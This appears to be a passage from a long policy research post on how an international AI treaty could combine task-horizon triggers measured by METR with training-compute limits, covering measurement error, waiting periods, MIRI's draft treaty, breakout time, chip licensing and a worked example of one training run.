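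The model's horizon can also rise after inspectors measure it. Suppose they measure 100 hours and clear a model for release. If the company then improves its post-training as much as Anthropic apparently did between Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon rises to about 230 hours without a new pretraining run.

Better tools can have a similar effect. In March 2026, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours, Cotra pointed out that agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, and the tasks had unusually precise specifications. She thought agents already had horizons above 100 hours on work of that kind. People were also experimenting with software that divides a project among a team of agents.

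A clearance should therefore cover a particular set of weights with a particular scaffold, and lapse when the company changes either. This works while the company controls the weights. Once it publishes them for download, anyone can train the model further or give it new tools, and inspectors have no one to ask for a retest.

### How precise the measurement is

METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR researcher who explained this result said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The error had historically been about a factor of 2 in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper end was 5.5 times the estimate.

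The upper end of the interval is so high because few tasks in the suite were still beyond the model. According to Cotra, the suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks at random. In some samples, the model can do most of the long tasks, so the fitted curve doesn't fall to a 50% success rate until a much greater task length.

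Running the same tasks more often would help little, because most repetitions give the same result. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Narrowing the interval requires more tasks, and as a rough rule, its width on a logarithmic scale is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Cutting the upper error from a factor of 5.5 to a factor of 2 would take about six times as many long tasks, or 114 instead of 19. If each task took a person a month, timing one person once on every task would require about 19,000 hours of skilled work.

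Precision matters legally because the treaty has to state which number counts. If a model has a measured horizon of 80 hours, with an interval as wide in proportion as the one for Opus 4.6, its true horizon could be anywhere from 35 to 440 hours. A treaty that requires the upper end of the interval to be below 167 hours could then accept measurements only up to 30 hours. If the upper end were only a factor of 2 above the measurement, as it was historically, the treaty could accept 83 hours. Under the same standard, a forecast with a typical error of a factor of 2 would pass at up to 43 hours, so a measurement near the top of a task suite can be less useful than a decent forecast. This comparison slightly favors the forecast, because the forecast starts from the measured horizon of an earlier model.

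The treaty could avoid part of the problem by defining its trigger relative to a reference model, for instance as six times the horizon of a named model measured at 27 hours. METR notes that comparisons between models have somewhat smaller errors, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

The analysis adds its own uncertainty. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes correcting a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. A 20% reduction would move a model from 190 hours, above the trigger, to 152 hours, below it. ErnestScribbler found that intervals widen by another 14% once they include the uncertainty in the human times.

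Even with the longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update, capabilities are getting harder to measure. Kinniment and colleagues report that models now usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. That makes human performance a less useful yardstick for the strongest models. The update also covers work that a program can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, states that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A model's time horizon could therefore exceed a month on checkable tasks while the model falls well short on tasks that need judgement, and a treaty would have to choose one kind of task or set a trigger for each.

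Evaluators already rely on more than task scores. METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, based mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic told it. In its later and much deeper assessment of Anthropic, METR found that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations. These judgements may well be sound, but a company could dispute them almost as easily as it could dispute a forecast. The argument that measurement avoids disputes is therefore weaker than it was when models had one-hour horizons.

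### What a late halt can do

Once the result is in, the body can still give three kinds of order.

| Order | What it can still prevent | What it comes too late for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lock up the finished model | Its release, and further training of its weights | Stolen copies and work the model has already done |
| Bar the model from AI research | Its help with future models | Improvements the company has already made with it |
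| Bar the successor's training | A model with a still longer horizon | The model that passed the trigger |

Locking up a model can mean deleting its weights or keeping them in a secure facility where only safety researchers can use them. Either way, the company loses most of the value of a training run it has already paid for. It will press the inspectors hard to settle on an estimate of 160 hours instead of 175, and because the intervals above are so wide, it will find honest experts who agree. A company refused permission before training loses a plan and some preparation, so it has less reason to fight the decision.

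To bar a model from research, the treaty has to define research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for a limit on the compute that companies use to improve AI. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some safety work and product development, and to count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because missing capabilities work does more damage than wrongly counting other work.

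Westover and Sheffield's definition treats activities that need little compute as negligible, which makes sense when the aim is to limit compute. A treaty banning the use of a model for research would need to change that part of the definition, because a researcher could ask a barred model for a better training recipe in a single conversation. That would use almost no compute and might improve every later run. The ban should therefore cover all access by the staff who design and train models, however brief.

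### When one model's result decides about the next

An order barring the successor lets a company train model N+1 only if model N's measured horizon is below the trigger. This seems the easiest order to enforce, because inspectors only have to prevent a large training run from starting. It still allows one model to cross the trigger, and how far that model overshoots depends on how much the horizon grows in one generation.

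From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the measured horizon grew by a factor of 2.4 in two and a half months, from about 5 to about 12 hours. If model N comes in just under the 167-hour trigger, the company may train its successor, and the same growth would give model N+1 a horizon of about 400 hours. On the 2026 trend, the horizon would grow only 1.6-fold over the same period, to 270 hours. If model N is instead equally likely to fall anywhere within one generation's growth below the trigger, on a logarithmic scale, its successor would typically exceed the trigger by a factor equal to the square root of the growth factor, or about 1.5 for growth of 2.4.

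The calculation assumes that the company waits for the result before it starts the next run, but companies don't currently do this. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and METR added the model's horizon to its public chart on 19 December. Opus 4.6 came out seven weeks later, so Anthropic had almost certainly begun training it before the Opus 4.5 result was public. If model N's result arrives in time to stop only model N+2, two generations of growth happen before the halt, and the overshoot can reach a factor of 5.8, or about 960 hours.

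Forcing companies to wait for testing makes the increase in task horizons between generations larger. With four months of training and two of testing, horizons grow 3.2-fold per generation at the 2026 pace. Cutting the test to two weeks would reduce this to 2.4-fold. A standing team of testers with tasks ready in advance would therefore help the body more than the team's small share of the budget might suggest.

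### A waiting period before research use

Amodei's essay of November 2026 proposes a rule for the weeks just after training. He opposes a general pause but wants a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI, in a passage Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to enhance future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

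With a horizon trigger, a 60-day wait before internal use would keep a developer from using an untested model for research. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, so 60 days leaves time for a second test and a decision. If the model turns out to be above the trigger, the developer won't yet have used it to build anything. The wait wouldn't prevent the model's creation, protect its weights from theft, or stop the developer from using older models to train a successor.

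Anthropic has begun with a shorter version. *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0", a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Fourteen days would be just enough for METR's usual evaluation if nothing went wrong.

The critics consider the proposal useful but too weak. They estimate how far each wait would push back later milestones.

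| Wait before research use | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). They explain that the delay is short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two. Lifland calls his assumptions generous because his model starts the wait in January 2027 and applies it to every small improvement. A law limited to "significantly greater capabilities" might let a company advance in steps too small to trigger the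 wait. He recommends a longer wait, and he doubts that a slowdown in the United States alone could last long enough without an agreement with China. He also estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining adds only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime.

All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI takeoff, so they don't confirm each other. They also measure how long a wait would delay superintelligence, whereas a treaty body needs to keep an untested model out of research until the test is finished. A 60-day wait would do that even if it delayed superintelligence by only four months. If the body then did nothing with the test result, the critics' figures would be the right measure of what the wait had achieved.

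### When a lower trigger makes up for lateness

A treaty can allow for late measurement by setting its trigger below the horizon it is meant to prevent. Suppose no model should exceed 167 hours and each generation multiplies the horizon by 2.4. The trigger should then be 70 hours, because the successor of a model just under 70 should reach about 167. Allowing for a factor of 2 in measurement error lowers the trigger to 35 hours. Also allowing for a 2.3-fold gain from later post-training lowers it to 15 hours, which the best public models, at 27 hours, have already passed. All of these allowances are unlikely to be needed in full at once. But even a 35-hour trigger leaves little room, since at the 2026 pace the frontier grows from 27 to 35 hours in about six weeks.

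A lower trigger also gives up much of the advantage of waiting, because the body would halt a company with a 40-hour model over what its next model might do. Such a rule still relies on a forecast, with the growth rate fixed in the treaty instead of estimated for each run, and it will stop harmless runs just as rules based on other forecasts do.

The lower trigger is still reasonable if growth per generation is fairly steady and the world could live with the model that sets off the halt, even if someone stole it. It fails when a new method produces a much larger jump. The estimated horizon grew 12-fold from GPT-4o to o3, and a trigger that allowed for that much growth would have to be at 14 hours. The lower trigger would also fail if Nguyen and Fithian's curve flattened for tasks longer than 30 hours, because growth measured below that length would then understate the growth above it.

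The company can produce a large jump just by using more compute. If the exponent is 0.5, a successor with 40 times the effective compute has a horizon 6.3 times as long, so the trigger would have to be at 26 hours. With 100 times the effective compute, it would have to be at 17 hours. A rule based only on model N's horizon doesn't limit the size of the next run, so no fixed trigger is low enough for every run the company might choose.

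## Whether a horizon trigger needs a compute limit

The obvious remedy is to limit the size of the next run as well. The argument for joining a compute limit to a horizon trigger has four steps:

1. To stop a model from being made, a treaty body needs a signal before the model crosses the trigger.
2. A measured horizon isn't available until after the crossing.
3. A company can declare a run's training compute beforehand, inspectors can check it, and a treaty can cap it.
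4. Therefore a horizon trigger needs a compute limit.

### How far the argument holds

If states only want the treaty to keep long-horizon models off the market, they can wait for a finished model and forbid its release. The treaty body needs an earlier signal if states also worry that the weights could be stolen, or that a company could use a model before inspectors have tested it.

Inspectors can measure checkpoints during training, so a measured horizon doesn't always come too late. Suppose a checkpoint has a horizon of 50 hours, corrected for full post-training. If the horizon scales with effective compute to the power of 0.5, it should reach about 70 hours when effective compute doubles. Inspectors can rely on that figure only if the company has to stop for another test at that point. This requirement is already a compute limit, and it rises each time a checkpoint passes. Similarly,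 inspectors can infer little about a finished model's successor until someone fixes how much larger the successor may be.

The claim about compute is the most secure of the four. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second will perform about 3.5 × 10^25 in 100 days, whatever the company trains on them. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that regulators can estimate compute before training and verify it afterwards. Large runs cost millions of dollars, so a threshold also exempts universities and small companies. Caputo (2025) describes how pretraining also let regulators use companies' chip and energy use to track which ones were scaling up and to roughly predict a new model's advance.

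The body needs a limit on something that inspectors know before the run produces its model, but training compute is only one candidate. A treaty could also limit the training data, the methods a company may use, or the AI systems that help its researchers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several alternatives. Model architecture is hard to quantify, and there is no standard way to measure data quality. The number of parameters tends to rise with compute but is harder to monitor. Compute is the most practical choice because inspectors can count it, but that advantage could disappear.

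A compute limit also isn't enough by itself. Under the power law, the horizon depends on effective compute, so a company that has reached a fixed limit can still lengthen its models' horizons with better methods.

Apart from early warning, counting compute is needed to enforce a halt. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that every proposal for slowing AI needs the ability to restrict inputs, even if it restricts nothing until some condition is met. A horizon trigger is one such proposal. If inspectors measure a horizon of 200 hours and the body orders a halt, it has to state which training must stop. "All AI training" would include a student's program for recognising handwriting, so the order will probably set a maximum number of operations. The body then has to verify that no data centre is running anything larger. It can't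 build the means to do so in the week after the trigger, so even a treaty that doesn't limit compute beforehand must have the means to enforce a limit ready by then.

### A ban above 10^24 operations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task, would limit compute from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out its draft treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would sort training runs by size.

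| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Declaration, advance approval and monitoring; authorities can pause the run |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban, including for models made before the treaty |

*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why MIRI proposes compute thresholds, even though it would ideally set thresholds on capabilities. Developers learn a model's capabilities too late. They can also cross a capability threshold by accident, which is much harder with a compute threshold because they know the size of a run before it starts.

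Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear and because waiting makes the eventual controls more intrusive. Once a model that can cause catastrophic harm exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as what companies train. A treaty triggered only by a measured 167-hour horizon would face the same problem.

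The limit is far below the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and MIRI estimates that a run at 10^24 would cost around a million dollars. People could keep using older models that exceeded the limit. MIRI accepts that a threshold set too low would lose a great deal of value, but it compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right decision is to brake.

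A limit of 10^24 operations would at first be very strict for a treaty concerned only with a 167-hour horizon. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations has a 27-hour horizon. With an exponent of 0.5, the same methods would give a model trained with 10^24 operations a horizon of only 2.7 hours. But the limit would protect the trigger only temporarily. If methods improve threefold a year, models trained with 10^24 operations would reach 167 hours in about seven and a half years. If methods improve 35-fold a year, a rate that might explain the fast growth of 2026, those models would reach it in a little over two years.

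The draft also restricts research because of that erosion. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers would be powerful enough to matter. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Another discovery that large might come with little warning.

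Under the draft, governments would ban research that would advance general AI capabilities or undermine verification. They would enforce the ban through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Inspectors of approved training runs could also check the methods against a list of permitted ones, and an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research.

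Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here, partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. That number will matter less as AI systems learn to do the research. MIRI acknowledges that verification would become harder if many people had access to such systems, and METR has found that AI accelerates research at Anthropic. A research ban would therefore be easiest to enforce if it began before models could do much of the work, which is a reason to act early rather than wait for a long horizon.

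### Compute as a filter

A compute threshold can also be used to select runs for inspectors to test, without limiting which runs may go ahead. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using a threshold this way, as a trigger for further scrutiny, because compute is an imprecise indicator of how harmful a model may be.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers whose models exceed a compute threshold would have to submit to audits by government AI safety institutes, including tests during development at intervals the institutes approve. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to ensure that development paused. Separate audits would cover the developer's security and management, and cloud providers would have to report how much compute their customers use.

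A horizon trigger would fit easily into this design as one of the results that oblige a state to pause development. The compute threshold determines which training runs are covered, checkpoint tests measure their horizons, and the trigger determines whether the state must pause.

A filter can have a much lower compute threshold than a ban because its mistakes do less harm. A company whose harmless run is caught by a filter has to do an unnecessary test, but under a ban it would lose the model. Even so, the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their first thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Several add higher thresholds, and one would allow only an international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP and forbid everyone to exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

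The filter doesn't limit how much compute a company can use between tests. Inspectors may measure a checkpoint's horizon at 60 hours and approve it. The company can then use ten times the effective compute before the next test and reach a horizon of 190 hours. The treaty needs to set test intervals in units of compute and prohibit the company from training past a scheduled test. The filter then becomes a compute limit that rises when test results are good.

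### Frontier models below 10^26

The case for compute thresholds weakened considerably in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of that year's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs don't grow much. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run.

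California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models count as frontier models. Neither law bans larger runs, but if a horizon treaty tested only models above that threshold, it would miss some of the best ones. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

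The disclosure covers most of the models but not necessarily the strongest, so it is less damaging than it first appears. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it very bad news for treaties that rely on verifying compute, and noted that the count includes post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the compute behind frontier models, argued that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 and that methods found since then are three times as efficient. In that case, a company would still need 10^26 to match Fable 5.0 today, and more to match Fable 5.2. These are an outsider's guesses, but they show that a limit near 10^26 might still constrain the strongest models.

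The simplest response is a lower threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. But a lower threshold is harder to enforce. The table assumes a four-month run on Nvidia's H100 chips, with each chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and uses Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000 for 16 chips.

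| Training compute | H100 chips needed | Cost of the chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 24,000 | about $750 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 2,400 | about $75 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 240 | about $7.5 million |

A cluster of 24,000 chips is hard to hide, while 240 might fit in an ordinary office building. MIRI would require every group of more than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility, though it admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find every cluster that small. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP even at full speed.

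A compute limit also has to fall as methods improve. To hold effective compute constant, a limit of 10^26 must drop to 10^25 in about two years if efficiency triples annually, or in less than eight months if it rises 35-fold a year. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review has states meet at least once a year to revise the limit, while another recommends revising it every couple of months. At the 35-fold rate, companies could lengthen horizons about sixfold in a year under an unchanged limit, or by about a third in two months.

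Horizon measurements can also show how fast methods are improving, which the body setting the compute limit needs to know when revising it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes lowering the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. If a model with a 27-hour horizon used to take 8 × 10^25 operations and a new one takes 2 × 10^25, the body would divide its limit by four. A horizon trigger therefore depends on a compute limit, which itself depends almost as much on capability measurements. Because methods improve before the improvement is measured, the limit also needs a margin for methods that nobody has tested yet.

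None of these changes limits the research that produces the efficiency gains. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A treaty could also limit that compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithmic progress, growth slows if experiment compute stays fixed. AI systems that do research run on chips too, so a limit on all research compute would cover them.

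### Gains after pretraining and during use

A limit that counts only pretraining would miss much of recent progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

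A limit on total compute, even one that counts every stage as McCandlish's figure does, can miss a small stage that matters a great deal, so MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 operations for post-training makes sense. If DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations in all and spent 3.75% of that on reinforcement learning, the share Khatri and colleagues give for R1-Zero, that stage took about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, and MIRI's limit would have blocked it. A company that learned to do the same training with half the compute would be allowed to proceed, so this limit has to fall over time too.

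The treaty must also add up compute over a model's whole history. Otherwise a company could post-train an old model with 9 × 10^22 operations, stop, and do it again the next month. A similar question arises when a company trains a small model on a large one's answers, since the small model benefits from the large one's training but its own run may be tiny. The treaty could count the compute that produced the answers, but that would capture only part of this benefit. Counting all of the large model's training would capture the rest, but would also put almost every model that learns from another over the limit.

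Another problem is that a limit on training compute doesn't prevent users from using more compute on each task, which may lengthen the horizon. On AIME, a mathematics competition, models have gone from solving about 20% of the problems to about 80% when given 100 times as much compute per problem. If performance on METR's tasks improved as much, the horizon would be 25 times as long, assuming the slope from the earlier invented example. Performance on real projects would probably improve less, because more thinking can't replace skills a model lacks.

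A horizon trigger can account for the gains from spending more to run a model better than a compute limit can. If the treaty specifies a generous budget for each test, the measured horizon includes most of what a user could gain by spending more. Inspectors might set the budget at what a skilled person would be paid for the same task. As computing gets cheaper, the same budget would buy more attempts and longer reasoning, so inspectors would have to retest old models occasionally.

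### Thresholds based on breakout time

A September 2026 proposal would replace fixed thresholds with a period of time. It borrows from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. Negotiators call this interval the breakout time. For AI, it would be the time a skilled, well-funded team needs to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one.

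The proposal calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years because forecasts of AI progress are poor and its author wants to be confident that the true figure is at least one year, long enough for slow institutions to react. An AI counts as dangerous here if it could improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. The author thinks full self-improvement is only one to two years away at the current pace, so the treaty would have to undo some progress, probably by destroying the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

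A breakout time can be translated into a limit on horizons. If horizons become dangerous at 167 hours and a violator's horizons double at a steady rate, the longest permitted horizon depends on that rate.

| Violator's doubling time | Permitted horizon for one year's breakout time | For two years | For three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months (the 2026 pace) | 17 hours | 1.6 hours | 10 minutes |
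| 7 months | 51 hours | 16 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 14 months | 92 hours | 51 hours | 28 hours |

If a violator can keep up the 2026 pace, requiring a two-year breakout time rules out even GPT-5. If tight controls slow the violator to one doubling every 14 months, states can keep today's 27-hour models and still have slightly more than three years of breakout time. The proposal describes the same trade-off, in which a pause that allowed GPT-6 with a given number of chips might be about as safe as one that allowed a weaker model with twice as many.

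States that use breakout time still need a compute limit, because limiting chips is one of the main ways to lengthen that time. But they can use breakout time to decide how tight the limit should be and when to change it. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the body could lower the permitted number of chips or withdraw the strongest model until the breakout time was long enough again.

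Nobody can measure a breakout time, because it is a forecast about a hypothetical team. The forecast also has to allow for the help that team would get from existing models. A body that struggles to predict the horizon of a declared run would find breakout time even harder to predict. Breakout time is therefore more useful for setting the treaty's limits every few months than for deciding on a particular run.

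### Moving compute away from capability research

The AI Futures Project would limit the share of compute that companies spend on capability research instead of the size of each training run. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capability research, which includes training new models, and 19% on serving customers. They would cap capability research at 15% from January 2027 and let the company use the rest for customers and safety. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They say that a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover and that governments should use the year to agree on something more durable.

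Under Dean and Larsen's plan, a company would classify every job in its compute logs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the result. To discourage false labels, they suggest that each report describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company classified as unrelated to capabilities. Anthropic already publishes figures on how it divides its compute and plans to have embedded evaluators verify them.

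The cap is attractive for a horizon treaty because it slows both parts of effective compute, leaving companies less compute for large runs and less for the experiments that improve their methods. Lifland argues that delaying only the training runs would leave a stock of unused improvements, much as a loss limit would. Reallocation builds up a stock of chips, which Larsen and colleagues concede a company could move back to capability research as soon as the cap ended.

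*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Shifting compute to safety research delays new capabilities only if it is taken from capability research rather than from customers. In Gan's baseline case, taking compute from customers early on for safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, nearly as much as the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. This is an argument against the cap if its only aim is to support safety research, but a treaty meant to keep horizons below a certain length needs the delay.

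But a cap on shares doesn't stop any particular run. Cutting capability compute from 64% to 15% would make a typical run about 4.3 times smaller, which halves its horizon if the exponent is 0.5. At the 2026 pace, that is less than four months of progress, and the rest of the estimated delay has to come from slower research. A company could also use its whole 15% for one large run. Or it could buy more chips, since 15% of a growing total may soon exceed 64% of the old one. The treaty would also need to limit individual runs to protect a 167-hour trigger.

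Combining the cap with capability tests would make the response more gradual. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company publishes, which leaves 5% for everything else. Regulators would adjust the minimums as they measured capabilities. If they measured horizons, a company's research share could shrink steadily as its models approached 167 hours. Companies would then have less reason to dispute whether a model had reached 160 hours or 175, because they would lose a little research compute rather than the whole model.

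As an alternative to these minimums, Lifland and colleagues would restrict the models companies use for research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. At the 2026 pace, such models have less than a fifth of the horizon of frontier models. Companies would have weaker AI help with improving their methods, but the rule would not directly limit their compute.

### Stopping a run at its limit

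Whatever the limit, something has to stop a training run that reaches it. In the simplest arrangement, the company declares a budget of operations and inspectors compare it with the chips' logs. But by the time the inspectors object, a company that exceeded its budget has already trained the model. Al Ramiah and colleagues want the chips to stop the run themselves.

Offline licensing is one of several proposed ways to limit compute. Each chip receives a budget of operations and, once it has used them up, shuts down or slows severely until an authority issues a new licence. The chip needs no internet connection, so the method also works in isolated data centres. Companies could install it on existing chips through a firmware update (a change to the chip's built-in software), and Al Ramiah and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it could be ready within a year. But a well-funded company could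 probably tamper with the firmware or forge a licence.

A sealed processor beside each chip would be much harder to defeat. It would count operations and attach a digital receipt to each intermediate result. An auditor could follow the receipts from the finished weights back to the random numbers training began with, and add up the compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a company might still evade the limit by splitting one large run into many small ones, so inspectors would have to compare records from different clusters. The hardware also needs several years of research. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) found in August that a small group of engineers was still working on the technology a slowdown would require.

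Limiting the number of chips that can work together is quicker to arrange, since a data centre can install slower cables. This limit is becoming less useful because Google DeepMind has shown that companies can spread training across distant groups of chips with about a hundredth of the bandwidth they used to need.

Licences could tie the compute limit to the horizon trigger. The authority would first license an eighth of the planned compute, enough to reach the first checkpoint test. If the checkpoint passed, it would license the run up to a quarter, then a half, then the full amount. The authority would not extend the licence without a test result, so a late or disputed measurement would delay the company instead of letting the run continue. Inspectors would no longer need an emergency order to stop a run while the model kept improving.

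This works best on chips used only for training. Most large companies use the same kinds of chips to serve customers, and a licence that ran out would cut off those customers too. The authority could set separate budgets for training and use if inspectors could tell the two apart. They probably can for pretraining, because thousands of chips work on the same weights in a regular pattern. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. Dean and Larsen classify those attempts as internal use of a model. To identify them as training, an inspector has to find out whether the company later trains on the results.

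Until chips can enforce a compute budget securely, people will have to enforce it. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Inspectors can then check which jobs are running and, if the treaty grants the power, have the cluster shut down when the licensed compute runs out.

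## A worked example: one training run from application to decision

The rule in this example is an illustration that combines the methods already described into one procedure, with a limit at each stage of a training run. No state or treaty body has adopted it.

| Stage | Limit | Order if the run exceeds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | Forecast horizon of 53 hours | Bar the run or approve a smaller one |
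| Training | Compute limit worked out from that forecast | Stop the run |
| Checkpoint tests | Tested horizon of 79 hours | Stop the run |
| Post-training | Separate compute budget, with the same 79-hour line | Stop post-training |
| Finished model | Measured horizon of 167 hours | Lock up the model and bar its successor |

### The application

The applicant wants to train a successor to its best model, which has a task horizon of 27 hours, as long as any that Kinniment and colleagues measured in a public model. The treaty's trigger is 167 hours, and the treaty body accepts a 5% chance that a run will cross it. If forecasts are typically off by a factor of 2, the error margin is a factor of 3.1, and the highest permitted forecast is 167/3.1, or about 53 hours.

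The successor's horizon may therefore be about twice its predecessor's. With an exponent of 0.5, that takes roughly four times the effective compute:

permitted effective compute = (53.4 / 27)^(1/0.5) ≈ 3.9 times the predecessor's

Inspectors can't enforce this number directly, because they can count operations but not effective compute. They have to estimate how much of the 3.9 will come from better methods and limit the training compute to the rest.

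### Converting the forecast into a compute limit

The predecessor took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, and the new run would start six months after the predecessor's did. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods have historically improved 3.5-fold a year. If that rate holds, they improve by a factor of √3.5, or about 1.9, in six months. The company may then use 3.9/1.9, or about 2.1, times the predecessor's training compute, which is roughly 10^26 operations.

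The historical rate is probably too low for 2026. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold a year, which requires 10², or 100, times the effective compute if the exponent is 0.5. If the compute used per run grows fourfold a year, better methods have to account for the remaining factor of 25. (The 35-fold rate mentioned earlier came from the same calculation with an exponent of 0.454 and compute growing 4.5-fold.) At 25-fold a year, methods improve by a factor of 5 in six months, so the limit is 3.9 × 10^25 operations, or about 0.8 (3.9/5) times the predecessor's training compute.

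So the company would get less compute than it used to train the predecessor. If it repeated that run with the new methods, the model's horizon would be 27 × √5, or about 60 hours, which is above the 53-hour ceiling. The limit falls below the predecessor's compute after about five months at the 25-fold rate, or 13 months at the 3.5-fold rate.

The body can't look up the right rate, because the 95% interval that Whitfill and colleagues give for algorithmic progress, 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year, includes both values. Across that interval, the limit falls from 2.8 to 0.6 times the predecessor's compute. The fourfold growth in compute is also uncertain, since it rests on a 2024 estimate, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that runs may have grown more slowly. If runs hadn't grown at all, methods would account for the whole hundredfold gain, and the limit would be 0.4 times the predecessor's compute.

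The company will argue for a low rate. In this example, its tests of the old and new recipes on small models are inconclusive, so the body adopts the 25-fold rate and licenses 3.9 × 10^25 operations.

### How the exponent and the margin change the limit

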